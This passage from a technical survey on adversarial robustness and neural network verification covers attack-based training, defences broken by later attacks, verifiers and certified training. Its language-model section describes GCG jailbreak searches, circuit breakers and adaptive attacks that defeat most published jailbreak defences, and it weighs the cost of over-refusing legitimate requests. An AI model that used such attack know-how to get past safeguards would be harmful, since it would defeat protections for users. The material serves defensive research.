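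The team forecast that, with existing methods and unlimited perfect pictures, human-level robustness on CIFAR-10 would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. The number of years is very uncertain because the forecast extrapolates to several hundred million times the computation of the team's largest run. Better algorithms or architectures could also change the trend. Still, the forecast makes it hard to defend a plan that relies only on scaling current adversarial training.

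The formula also predicted that robust accuracy would level off at about 90%, so the team checked how well people did. Three of its members classified the 2,629 test pictures that the best model got wrong under attack. They were right on about 64%. If they had classified all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would have been 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid, because the attack had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class. Without those pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. A change of 8/255 can evidently alter the right answer on such small pictures, so a perfect score on this benchmark is not a sensible goal. The estimate of human performance is rough, since it comes from three people who worked on the study and the attacks were designed to fool the network.

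No later model had beaten this result on RobustBench by April 2026. In July, Bunzel found that the newest models on the leaderboard dated from 2024. On the available figures, the problem that Bartoldson and colleagues called unsolved is still unsolved, though researchers may simply have lost interest in an old benchmark.

### Why many defences failed later tests

Adversarial training became the standard defence partly because so many alternatives failed. Shafahi et al. write that Athalye et al. broke a series of published defences in 2018, and that PGD training was one of the few to survive.

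Some defences, like the one that combined noisy copies of each picture, scramble or hide the gradient but leave the adversarial examples in place. Suppose a developer rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before passing the picture to the network. A very small change almost never alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. But a change of eight steps can still push a value from one multiple to the next. An attacker can find harmful changes by computing the gradient as if the rounding were not there, then testing the resulting changes on the full system.

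RobustBench includes four defences from 2019 and 2020 that classify about 89% to 94% of clean pictures correctly but less than 2% under attack. More recent failures are smaller and easier to miss. Several teams have added a component to an adversarially trained network and reported a gain that disappeared under a stronger attack. The table below gives two examples. MeanSparse suppresses small variations in a network's internal features, and the other addition is a block based on differential equations. All figures in the table are robust accuracies from RobustBench.

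| Addition and data set | Original network | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (2024 network) | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-10 (2023 network) | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| Differential-equation block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |

In all four cases, the modified network ended up below the original. The stronger attacks on MeanSparse replaced the added component with a smooth approximation when computing gradients. For the differential-equation block, the attackers created adversarial examples on the original network and found that many also fooled the modified one. Gains from better data and larger networks have held up better than gains from components like these. Bunzel's July 2026 study still gave the outdated figure of 75.28% for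 MeanSparse and called it the most robust CIFAR-10 model.

### Changes the training did not include

Adversarial training teaches a model to withstand the changes that the inner loop searches for. A model trained on many small changes spread across a picture may still fail when an attacker makes large changes to a few pixels.

The two common distance measures allow different changes to a picture, and neither set of allowed changes contains the other. One measure limits the change to each colour value, here to 8/255, and the other limits the straight-line distance between the original and altered pictures. Changing all 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture by 8/255 moves it a straight-line distance of about 1.74, while RobustBench's straight-line tests allow only 0.5. However, an attacker can stay within 0.5 and still change a single value by about 127/255, sixteen times the limit covered by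 training with the first measure. Rotating a picture slightly can exceed both limits, since many values change a great deal even though the object stays the same.

*Auto-ART* (2026), which presents a tool for automated robustness testing, reports a worst-case gap of 23.5 percentage points across distance measures, averaged over ten models. All ten were CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench with published results at 8/255. A developer can train on several kinds of change, but each one adds computation to the search, and the developer has to think of it in advance.

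Adversarial training can also improve or worsen robustness to ordinary distribution shift. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) examines data in which a misleading feature usually agrees with the label, as the surgical ink did in the skin-lesion pictures. Another example is the background in a set of bird photographs where most water birds appear against water and most land birds against land.

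The effect depends partly on which feature separates the classes more clearly. Suppose the bird's shape has an average value of 1 for water birds and −1 for land birds, while the background has averages of 2 and −2, with equal noise in both. If the background almost always matches the bird, the best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the shape. An attack that moves each feature 0.5 towards the opposite class reduces the averages to 0.5 and 1.5. A classifier trained on the attacked data gives the background three times the weight of the shape, so it relies more on the misleading feature. If the shape were the clearer feature, the same attack would make the classifier rely more on shape.

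Wang and colleagues found a more favourable result when the misleading feature agreed with the label less often. On such moderately biased data, training on attacks that limit the change to each input separately reduced reliance on the misleading feature in a wide range of cases. They analysed linear classifiers and tested the analysis on artificial data. Their results are enough to show that a developer cannot assume that a system robust to attack will also be robust at a new hospital or with a different camera.

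### Adversarial training for language models

The two loops also apply to language models, but the search is harder because an attacker can't change a token by 2/255 and can only replace it with another token. GCG, the attack that Howe and colleagues used, uses the gradient to choose candidate replacements and then tests them. A full attack may run for hundreds of steps with hundreds of candidates at each, or over 100,000 evaluations of the model for a single prompt. Developers who train on such attacks must therefore use shorter searches, attack only a small share of the examples, or train another model to write the attacks, as OpenAI did with GPT-Red.

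Latent adversarial training avoids the search over text. A language model turns its input into lists of numbers, called activations, and passes them from layer to layer. These numbers can change by small amounts, so PGD works on them much as it does on pictures. When developers use this method to train a model to refuse harmful requests, the inner loop searches for a change in the activations that makes the harmful answer more likely. The outer loop then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite the change. Developers usually mix in ordinary conversations so that the model keeps its general abilities.

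Sheshadri and colleagues reported in 2024 that this approach protected against jailbreaks better than an established method that trained on text attacks, and used far less computation. But a change to the activations may not correspond to any text an attacker could write, so some of the training may go into resisting impossible attacks. A real prompt might also move the activations further than the radius allows.

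Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, do not require developers to search for attacks. The developer collects examples of harmful answers and trains the model so that its activations on them point in a very different direction from before. A second part of the training objective keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values. If a jailbreak gets the model to begin a harmful answer, the altered activations should make the rest of the answer incoherent. Zou and colleagues hoped that this would work against unfamiliar attacks, since it depends on the harmful answer and not on the wording of the prompt. In their tests on two open models, far fewer attacks succeeded and the models lost little general ability.

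As with image classifiers, the defence did worse in later tests. Schwinn and Geisler reported in 2024 that, after a few changes, an attack on the model's internal representation of the prompt succeeded every time. That attack needs access to the model's internals, which users of a closed chatbot lack. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences, including circuit breakers. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers for most of the defences had reported attack success rates close to zero. Commercial models such as Astra have improved since then, though mostly on fixed collections of attacks or in the developers' own tests.

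For a chatbot, the counterpart of lost clean accuracy is refusing legitimate requests. A model trained to refuse anything that resembles an attack may turn away a programmer who asks how to kill a process or a nurse who asks about a fatal dose. Even a small increase in such refusals affects many people because most requests are harmless. Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests are harmful, and that training reduces the share of these the model answers from 90% to 10%, which prevents 800 harmful answers. If the training also makes the model refuse one more of every hundred harmless requests, it turns away about 10,000 legitimate requests.

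Training on attacks can make a model less helpful, and this is easier to control for prompt injection than for jailbreaks. In prompt injection, the user has usually asked for something legitimate, so the model can ignore the hidden instructions and still finish the task. With a jailbreak, the model has to decide whether the user's own request is acceptable, and the same question may come from a nurse or from someone planning to poison a person.

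## Proving properties of a trained network

Even an adversarially trained network may fail against a stronger attack than those tried so far. Verification is an attempt to prove that no attack within the radius can succeed. It works on a finished network without changing its weights, so a developer could add it to the standard pipeline as a stricter final test.

### The question a verifier answers

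A specification has two parts. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, write the first part as Φ, a description of the inputs that the claim covers. The second part is a condition on the output, which they express as a number f that has to be positive. For a network N, the verifier must decide whether

f(N(x)) > 0 for every input x that satisfies Φ

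The verifier returns either "true" or "false" with a counterexample, an input for which the condition fails. In practice it may also run out of time.

For robustness around a picture x₀, Φ is the set of all pictures within the radius, and f is the score of the class the network chose for x₀ minus the highest score of any other class. If the network gives x₀ a score of 4.1 for "cat" and 2.3 for "dog", the next-highest class, then f is 1.8 at x₀, and the verifier has to show that f stays above zero for every picture in Φ. This proves only that the label stays the same, while certified accuracy also requires the label to be correct.

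Not all specifications concern small changes. For a network that estimates how many records a database search will return, a developer may want a proof that the estimate never falls when the search becomes broader.

### Why exact answers are hard

Most networks in this field are built from ReLU units. A ReLU unit computes max(0, z), so it either passes its input z on unchanged or outputs zero. Once it is fixed which of the two each unit does, the network becomes a linear function, and standard methods can find its lowest score quickly. But a network with K units has up to 2ᴷ such combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

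Verifiers can skip most of these combinations, but no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-hard, so a method that was fast for every ReLU network would also quickly solve a large family of notoriously difficult problems.

One of these problems shows why. The task is to decide whether each variable can be set to yes or no so that every condition in a list holds, with conditions such as "a or b or not c". Let each variable be a network input between 0 and 1, with 1 for yes. The unit ReLU(c − a − b) then outputs 1 if this condition fails and 0 for every other combination of zeros and ones. To exclude values in between, the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each input x, which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. A verifier that can decide whether any input makes all these quantities zero can therefore solve the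 original problem.

### Bounding every neuron

Verifiers therefore usually begin with an approximation. They work layer by layer, computing a range guaranteed to contain each neuron's value, until they have a range for the final score. If the lower end of that range is positive, the proof is complete.

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2. It has two hidden units:

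h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

The network is safe if h₁ + h₂ − 1.4 is always positive.

The simplest method, interval bounds, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Both x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ lie between 0.6 and 1.4. These values are positive, so the ReLU units pass them on unchanged, and h₁ and h₂ have the same range. Their sum is at least 1.2, so the score is at least −0.2. Because this lower bound is negative, it doesn't prove that the score is always positive.

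The bound is too low because it combines two cases that cannot occur together. h₁ reaches 0.6 only when x₂ is −0.2, and h₂ reaches 0.6 only when x₂ is 0.2. Linear bounds avoid the mistake by keeping each neuron as an expression in x₁ and x₂:

h₁ + h₂ − 1.4 = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) − 1.4 = 2x₁ − 1.4

x₂ cancels out. The lowest value of x₁ is 0.8, so the score is at least 0.2 and the network is safe. The bound is also exact, since the score really is 0.2 when x₁ is 0.8.

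Both ReLU units in this example always receive positive inputs. If a unit's input z can lie anywhere between a negative number l and a positive number u, no single line matches the unit, so the verifier encloses it between two:

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The slope α can be any number from 0 to 1, and some verifiers search for the value that gives the best final bound. The space between the two lines is the approximation error, which builds up from layer to layer.

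A verifier that stops here is incomplete, meaning it may fail to prove a true claim. A complete verifier always reaches an answer given enough time. In *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Maleki and colleagues, 2026), a slow but fairly precise incomplete verifier certified 22% of a set of handwritten digits in 156 minutes. When a faster verifier ran first and the slow one handled only the remainder, the pair certified 36% in 72 minutes, partly because the slow verifier had failed to finish on some digits when run alone. The network was the same in both cases, so the gain came entirely from the verifiers. At most 48% of the digits could have been robust.

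### Splitting the undecided cases

Complete verifiers remove the remaining error by dividing the problem. Suppose x lies between −1 and 1, and the score is

ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x) + 0.2

Its true minimum is 0.2. The best linear bounds replace ReLU(2x) with the line x/2 below it and ReLU(x) with the line (x + 1)/2 above it, which gives

x/2 − (x + 1)/2 + 0.2 = −0.3

This bound cannot prove safety, so the verifier considers two cases. If x is negative, both units output zero and the score is 0.2. If x is zero or more, both units pass their inputs on, and the score is 2x − x + 0.2 = x + 0.2, which is at least 0.2. Both cases are safe, and together they cover every input.

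This procedure is called branch and bound. In the version that Ren and colleagues describe, it runs as follows:

1. Compute a lower bound on the score for the whole problem.
2. If the bound is positive, this case is proved.
3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU unit and split the case in two, one where its input is negative and one where it is not.
4. Repeat for each new case until every case is proved, or until a case fails with every unit fixed.

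Each split removes the error from one unit, so the bound usually rises as the cases get smaller. Ren and colleagues used this pattern to let the verifier fix several units at once and search for the point at which the bound becomes positive. This reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30% on 500 image problems, although the worst-case time still grows exponentially.

### Aircraft that must not collide

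The best-known success of these methods is with ACAS Xu, a system that advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Its benchmark consists of 45 networks, each with 300 ReLU units in six layers. Each network takes five inputs describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. The system gives the instruction with the lowest score.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten specifications for these networks in 2017. One requires that a network never report "no conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and coming closer. They proved that most of the networks meet this specification and found counterexamples to some of the other specifications.

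The proof covers a continuous range of physical situations, most of which no test would include. The proof is possible because aviation experts can state the forbidden output precisely and because there are only five inputs. A verifier can cut each input's range into ten pieces, which gives 100,000 boxes to check. Cutting the range of each of the 3,072 values in a small colour picture into just two pieces would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes.

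The proof covers only the network. Whether two real aircraft stay apart also depends on the sensors, the pilots and how the aircraft move, so showing that they will requires a proof about the whole system.

Verification has become much faster since then. The first checks took anywhere from seconds to days, and some never finished. The verification competition now runs all 186 combinations of network and specification and limits each to 116 seconds.

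### The 2026 competition

That competition is the best public measure of the field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups. Besides ACAS Xu, these covered image and malware classifiers, a drone controller, and networks that predict power flows or the remaining life of aircraft parts. The organisers ran every tool on rented machines of equal cost. Tools gained ten points for a correct answer and none for a timeout, and lost 150 for a wrong answer.

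Most of the networks have between a few thousand and a few million parameters. The largest, the image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million, but some of its tasks let the attacker change only one pixel. Another network has 67 million parameters but only two inputs. A network's size is thus a poor guide to how hard it is to verify, since the difficulty also depends on how many inputs can change and how many units are undecided.

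| Tool | Tasks settled | Proofs | Counterexamples | Wrong answers or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 1,947 | 1,161 | none listed |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 1,586 | 1,093 | none listed |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 94% of the tasks by combining linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), reports that α,β-CROWN had also won the year before, when only seven tools completed the evaluation.

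SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that runs a PGD attack and then computes linear bounds without splitting. It found 85% as many counterexamples as the winner but only 27% as many proofs. So an ordinary attack can find most of the failures in these tasks, and the sophisticated methods matter mainly for proving that no failure exists.

Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, came second. It scored within 3% of the winner, and the report lists no errors for it. AI systems can evidently speed up the writing of verifiers, though the absence of listed errors on these tasks doesn't prove that Vibecheck is correct.

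The 94% does not estimate how often verification would succeed in practice. The teams that enter the tools also vote on which groups of tasks go into the main track, and those who propose the tasks choose the networks, radii and time limits. One group of tasks tests whether an indoor robot still recognises an object when its camera moves by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre. But several groups exclude the easiest cases, which makes the score lower than it would be on a random sample.

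### Checks that run out of time

Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, ran a less selective test. He took six image classifiers trained to be easy to verify and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test pictures for each. Of the 60,000 checks, 2,994 were still undecided after 1,000 seconds each, a total of about 35 days of computing time.

About 1.3% of checks timed out on each network with a radius of 8/255, compared with 14.3% on the wider of two CIFAR-10 networks with a radius of 2/255. That wider network's true robust accuracy could therefore be anywhere from 60.3%, its certified accuracy, to 74.6%. A developer comparing it with another network could not be sure which was more robust.

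Networks from the standard pipeline are usually even harder to verify, because their training does nothing to keep the bounds tight. Some tools offer a weaker guarantee when a network is too large. NNV, which came fifth in the competition, can use a statistical method that scales better but gives only a probability that the specification holds. This kind of guarantee is useful against random disturbances but much less useful against an attacker.

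### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most verifiers treat a network as if it calculated with exact real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again, because the format doesn't have enough digits to store 16,777,217. A property correctly proven for the exact network can therefore fail to hold for the program that runs.

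*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested how much this matters, using a certifier that approves a picture if the winning score leads every other score by more than L × ε, where L is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of that lead. The certifier's own code had been formally verified, and it calculated with exact fractions.

Murray still found false certificates, where the running network gave different labels to two pictures that were certified to get the same one. On normally trained networks, these occurred only at radii of about two millionths or less, which are too small to matter in practice. He found none at the usual radii.

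Murray then took the role of an attacker who supplies the network. He added a million to the output of every unit in the last hidden layer of a digit classifier and adjusted the next layer to subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic the two changes cancel almost completely, but in floating-point arithmetic the huge numbers cause large rounding errors. The altered network was still 98.33% accurate, compared with 98.40% before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test pictures. For 24 of those, he found a picture within the radius that the network labelled differently. Similar tampering produced 204 false certificates on a set of clothing pictures and 370 on CIFAR-10, and his search may have missed others.

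Rounding is therefore a minor concern at ordinary radii for developers who train and verify their own networks. It matters much more to someone who downloads a network from a stranger and relies on a certificate. To address this, Murray calculates how far rounding could move the scores and requires a correspondingly larger lead. His certifier rejected all the false certificates he had found, took milliseconds per picture, and lost little certified accuracy except on CIFAR-10.

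Another approach is to verify the program code itself, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) provides 912 test problems for this purpose, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters.

Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained networks with hidden counterexamples and used them to expose bugs in leading verifiers. The 2026 competition included tasks of this type, along with 100 networks that encode logic problems with known answers, similar to the one described above. Its organisers also became stricter about rounding. In earlier years, they had accepted counterexamples that broke the input limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both be marked correct. They eventually want every verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program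 can check it.

### How far this is from language models

Chatbots use transformers, which are harder to bound than plain ReLU networks because they contain more kinds of non-linear operation. The competition includes tasks on two small image transformers with two or three layers and at most 76,000 parameters. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and the networks correctly classify only about 60% of clean CIFAR-10 pictures. The tasks use a perturbation radius of 1/255.

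Research on language models mostly concerns GPT-2, a model from 2019 whose smallest version has 124 million parameters. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, verified it one layer at a time because current verifiers cannot handle the full model. They wanted to know whether the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret a layer compute the same thing as the layer. For each layer, they took the activations produced by replacing words in a sentence with synonyms, enclosed them in a continuous region, and proved a limit on how much the outputs of the layer and its simplified network can differ within that region. The limit grew in later layers, and they confirmed with attacks that the real difference grew as well.

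These proofs don't cover what GPT-2 will write. Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing one word with a synonym changed the model's next-word prediction 21% of the time. A different next word isn't always a mistake, but even a better verifier could not prove that the prediction stays the same in the cases where it changes.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) analyzes GPT-2 from its input to its next-word prediction, using 50 text samples at each radius, which is the size of the change allowed in the numbers that represent the text. These changes are tiny, and real word substitutions are usually much larger. The method also multiplies its error estimate by a safety factor chosen through testing. With a factor of 1.5, some certificates were wrong. With a factor of 2, there were no errors in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model, but the share of samples certified at a radius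 of 0.002 fell from 54% to 40%. Because the certificates depend on a factor chosen this way, they are strong evidence but not proof.

Some obstacles are engineering problems. Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, point out that standard tools must fit the network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds into one processor's memory. They adapted methods used to train large models to spread this data across several processors. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen work towards a way of representing sets of values that suits large GPT models. Murray notes that researchers have applied sensitivity-based certificates to networks with a billion parameters. But the leading language models are more than a thousand times larger than GPT-2, and approximation errors accumulate with every layer.

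More memory would not solve the problem of specifying which outputs are forbidden. For ACAS Xu, the forbidden output is one of five instructions, but nobody has written a formula that separates harmful answers from harmless ones.

One partial solution is to verify a small filter in front of the language model. The competition's safeNLP tasks use classifiers with about 4,000 parameters that recognise, for instance, when a user asks whether they are talking to a machine. A separate language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The designers generate many rewordings of a sentence, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and use the verifier to try to prove that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box. A successful proof covers every rewording they generated and many others. However, a user may phrase the question in a way that falls outside the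 box, and the proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers.

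## Training networks to be provably robust

A developer can use certified training, which adjusts a network's weights to make its robustness easier to prove, instead of trying to verify a network trained in the standard way. Randomised smoothing works with almost any classifier. It adds random noise to many copies of an input, classifies each copy, and derives a guarantee from the size of the majority for the most common label. Researchers report certified accuracy for both methods, though usually for different kinds of change to the input.

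### Training on a worst-case bound

The loss in adversarial training is too low whenever the attack misses the most harmful change. Certified training uses a loss that may be too high but is never too low. For each picture, a fast incomplete verifier computes a lower bound on the correct class's lead over every other class within the radius. The developer then computes the loss as if the network had really produced that result, so that

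attack loss ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ bound loss

With two classes, the usual loss for a lead of m is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ). The values for one picture might be:

| How the lead is computed | Lead of the correct class | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered picture | 1.8 | 0.15 |
| Best attack found | 0.7 | 0.40 |
| True worst case | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Verifier's lower bound | −0.3 | 0.85 |

Adversarial training would try to reduce the loss of 0.40, and certified training the bound loss of 0.85. A lead of zero gives a loss of about 0.69, so once training brings the bound loss below that, the lower bound on the lead is positive and the proof for this picture is complete.

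The most successful methods compute the bound with intervals, a technique called interval bound propagation (IBP). At the start of training, the intervals are far too wide to be useful. Developers usually address this by starting with a radius of zero and increasing it gradually, as described in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). The original version of IBP needed hundreds of passes through the data for this stage, while shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the bound loss.

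### Why loose bounds train better

Training on tighter bounds has consistently given worse results than training on intervals, even though intervals are the loosest bounds in common use. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, give two explanations from earlier research.

One explanation, from Jovanović and colleagues, is that tighter bounds make the loss harder to minimise because they can cause it to jump. Some verifiers bound a ReLU unit from below by the line z if its input z reaches further above zero than below it, and by the constant 0 if it reaches further below. If z ranges from −1.00 to 1.01, the verifier uses the line z, whose lowest value is −1. If a tiny change in the weights shifts the range to −1.01 to 1.00, the verifier uses 0, so the lowest value jumps from −1 to 0. Gradient descent relies on small changes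 having predictable effects, so these jumps mislead it. Interval bounds avoid them because they change continuously with the weights.

Mao and colleagues found another reason, which is that training on intervals changes the network until the intervals are no longer so loose. The small network from the verification example shows how. Interval bounds failed there because x₂ enters the two hidden units with opposite signs. Let x₂ now have a weight of w, so that the units compute

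h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + w × x₂)
h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − w × x₂)

With x₁ between 0.8 and 1.2 and x₂ between −0.2 and 0.2, the true minimum of h₁ + h₂ − 1.4 is 0.2 for any w from 0 to 1. The interval bound is 0.2 − 0.4w, which is −0.2 when w is 1 and rises to 0.2 when w is 0. Training on the interval bound therefore pushes w towards zero, even though the network was already safe.

The same example suggests why certified training makes networks less accurate. If another part of the network needs x₂ to tell two classes apart, reducing the weight on x₂ loses useful information. The training penalises the network for being hard to analyse as well as for being fragile.

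### Combining attacks and bounds

Recent methods use the bound loss more sparingly. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and colleagues introduced in 2024, minimises

α × bound loss + (1 − α) × attack loss

In the two-class example, with α = 0.1, this is 0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.40, or about 0.45. That is below the true worst-case loss of 0.47, so the training loss no longer guarantees robustness. Instead, a complete verifier provides the guarantee by checking the network after training. The bound loss only has to keep the network simple enough for the verifier to succeed.

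Another method, SABR, computes intervals over a small box around a picture altered by an attack, instead of over the whole permitted region. Smaller boxes give tighter intervals but leave out some of the changes an attacker could make.

A small weight on the bound can be enough. Melis and colleagues tried weights α from 0.0005 to 0.05 in their own mixed loss. As they lowered α, accuracy on clean and attacked pictures rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, but fell sharply once the network became too complicated for the verifier.

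Two methods from 2026 also use a teacher, an adversarially trained network that guides the training of the certified one. In *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, De Palma (2026) trains the certified network to produce internal features similar to the teacher's. Melis and colleagues instead train it so that its output probabilities for an attacked picture match the teacher's for the clean one.

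De Palma's comparison of teacher and student networks with the same architecture shows what certified training adds. He ran the complete verifier on the first 500 test pictures.

| CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified accuracy (500 pictures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, radius 2/255 | 88.23% | 73.26% | 1.2% |
| Student, radius 2/255 | 81.55% | 70.71% | 64.4% |
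| Teacher, radius 8/255 | 78.16% | 41.62% | 0.0% |
| Student, radius 8/255 | 55.13% | 36.80% | 35.8% |

The students do somewhat worse than their teachers against known attacks, but the verifier can prove most of the students' robustness and almost none of the teachers'. At the larger radius, this provable robustness comes with a 23-percentage-point loss in clean accuracy.

### Networks with limited sensitivity

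Another way to make proofs easy is to limit how much the network can amplify any change. Its Lipschitz constant L, which measures this sensitivity, then leads directly to a certificate. For straight-line distance, the label cannot change within a radius of

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

An attacker can close a gap of m by lowering the top score by m/2 and raising the next one by m/2. This moves the list of scores by m/√2, which takes an input change of at least m/(√2 × L). If a network gives "cat" a score of 4.1 and "dog" 2.3, and L is 1, the radius is 1.8/√2, or about 1.27. If L is 1,000, the radius is about 0.0013.

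Calculating the certificate takes one forward pass. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe this as the least computation currently known for a certificate. By contrast, a complete verifier may take many minutes to check a single image on a network trained with intervals.

Every standard network without attention layers has a finite Lipschitz constant, but *LiST* (2026) points out that computing the exact value is NP-hard. Multiplying the layers' constants gives an upper bound that is easy to compute but usually much too high. For example, ten layers that can each double a change in their input have a combined bound of 1,024. This is usually an overestimate because the change that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. Designers therefore build every layer to have a constant of at most 1, so the product is also at most 1.

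A network can easily meet this limit if its layers shrink everything, but then its scores hardly differ and its certificates cover only tiny changes. Designers prefer orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect a list of numbers without changing its length, so the layer neither amplifies a change nor brings different pictures closer together.

Training these matrices used to take a lot of computation, and most earlier systems had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion in *LipNeXt*. Ordinary weight updates would make a matrix lose its orthogonality, so they update it by a small rotation, which they approximate with at most five extra matrix multiplications. Small errors accumulate, so after each pass through the data they replace each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

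Hu and colleagues also needed a way to combine information from neighbouring parts of a picture. Transformers use attention for this, but attention has no simple limit on its sensitivity. Image networks often use convolutions, which compute weighted sums of neighbouring values. Hu and colleagues proved that a convolution applied to a single channel preserves all distances only if it moves the values sideways, possibly reversing their signs. Their network therefore shifts some of its features by one position and leaves the rest in place.

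On ImageNet, LipNeXt raised certified accuracy at a straight-line radius of 1 by up to eight points over earlier networks of this kind, and accuracy kept improving as the models grew. This result is good evidence that proofs can extend to large networks designed for them, but it does not show how to certify existing chatbots, which rely on attention.

### Current results

Konstantin Kaulen used MTL-IBP to train the six classifiers in his timeout test, and Ladner and colleagues published the classifiers' accuracies in the report on the 2026 verification competition. The table compares the strongest of these classifiers for each setting with other recent results. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and pictures of 64 by 64 pixels. SortNet is a Lipschitz-limited network from 2022. Like the other methods in the table, it measures changes by the largest change to any colour value.

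| Data set and radius | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP, competition network | 83.54% | 66.04% | Ladner and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher's outputs | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Teacher's features | 81.59% | 64.43% | De Palma |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP, competition network | 57.19% | 35.49% | Ladner and colleagues |
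| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Teacher's outputs | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, competition network | 41.89% | 28.35% | Ladner and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Teacher's features | 43.86% | 27.61% | De Palma |

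Among these results, the competition network has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but other networks do better in the other two settings. SortNet leads at 8/255 but not at smaller radii, where its certified accuracy is only 56.94% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and 18.18% on TinyImageNet. De Palma suggests that ordinary ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at 8/255.

Differences of a point or two between methods mean little. When Melis and colleagues trained De Palma's method with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below the figure De Palma reported. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers had often tuned older methods poorly, which exaggerated the gains from newer ones. At 8/255, well-tuned plain interval training reached a certified accuracy of 35.35%, about the same as methods several years newer.

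The figures are probably also too high, because many teams choose their training settings using test-set results. Kaulen and colleagues did the same to keep their results comparable. When they chose the settings on separate images, the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy at 2/255 was worse for every method they tested.

Networks trained to be provably robust are much less accurate than ordinarily trained ones. The standard CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench gets about 5% of clean pictures wrong. The competition network for 2/255 gets 16% wrong, and the one for 8/255 gets 43% wrong. The networks differ in architecture, so training does not explain the whole gap. Results are even worse with more classes and more detailed pictures. On ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, De Palma's best network had 28.62% clean accuracy and 14.12% certified accuracy at 1/255.

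### Voting on noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives much higher figures on full-size ImageNet pictures. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved its standard guarantee in 2019. Their method turns any classifier into a smoothed one, which works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input.
2. Add independent random noise to every value in each copy, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
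3. Run the original classifier on each copy.
4. Return the class with the most votes.

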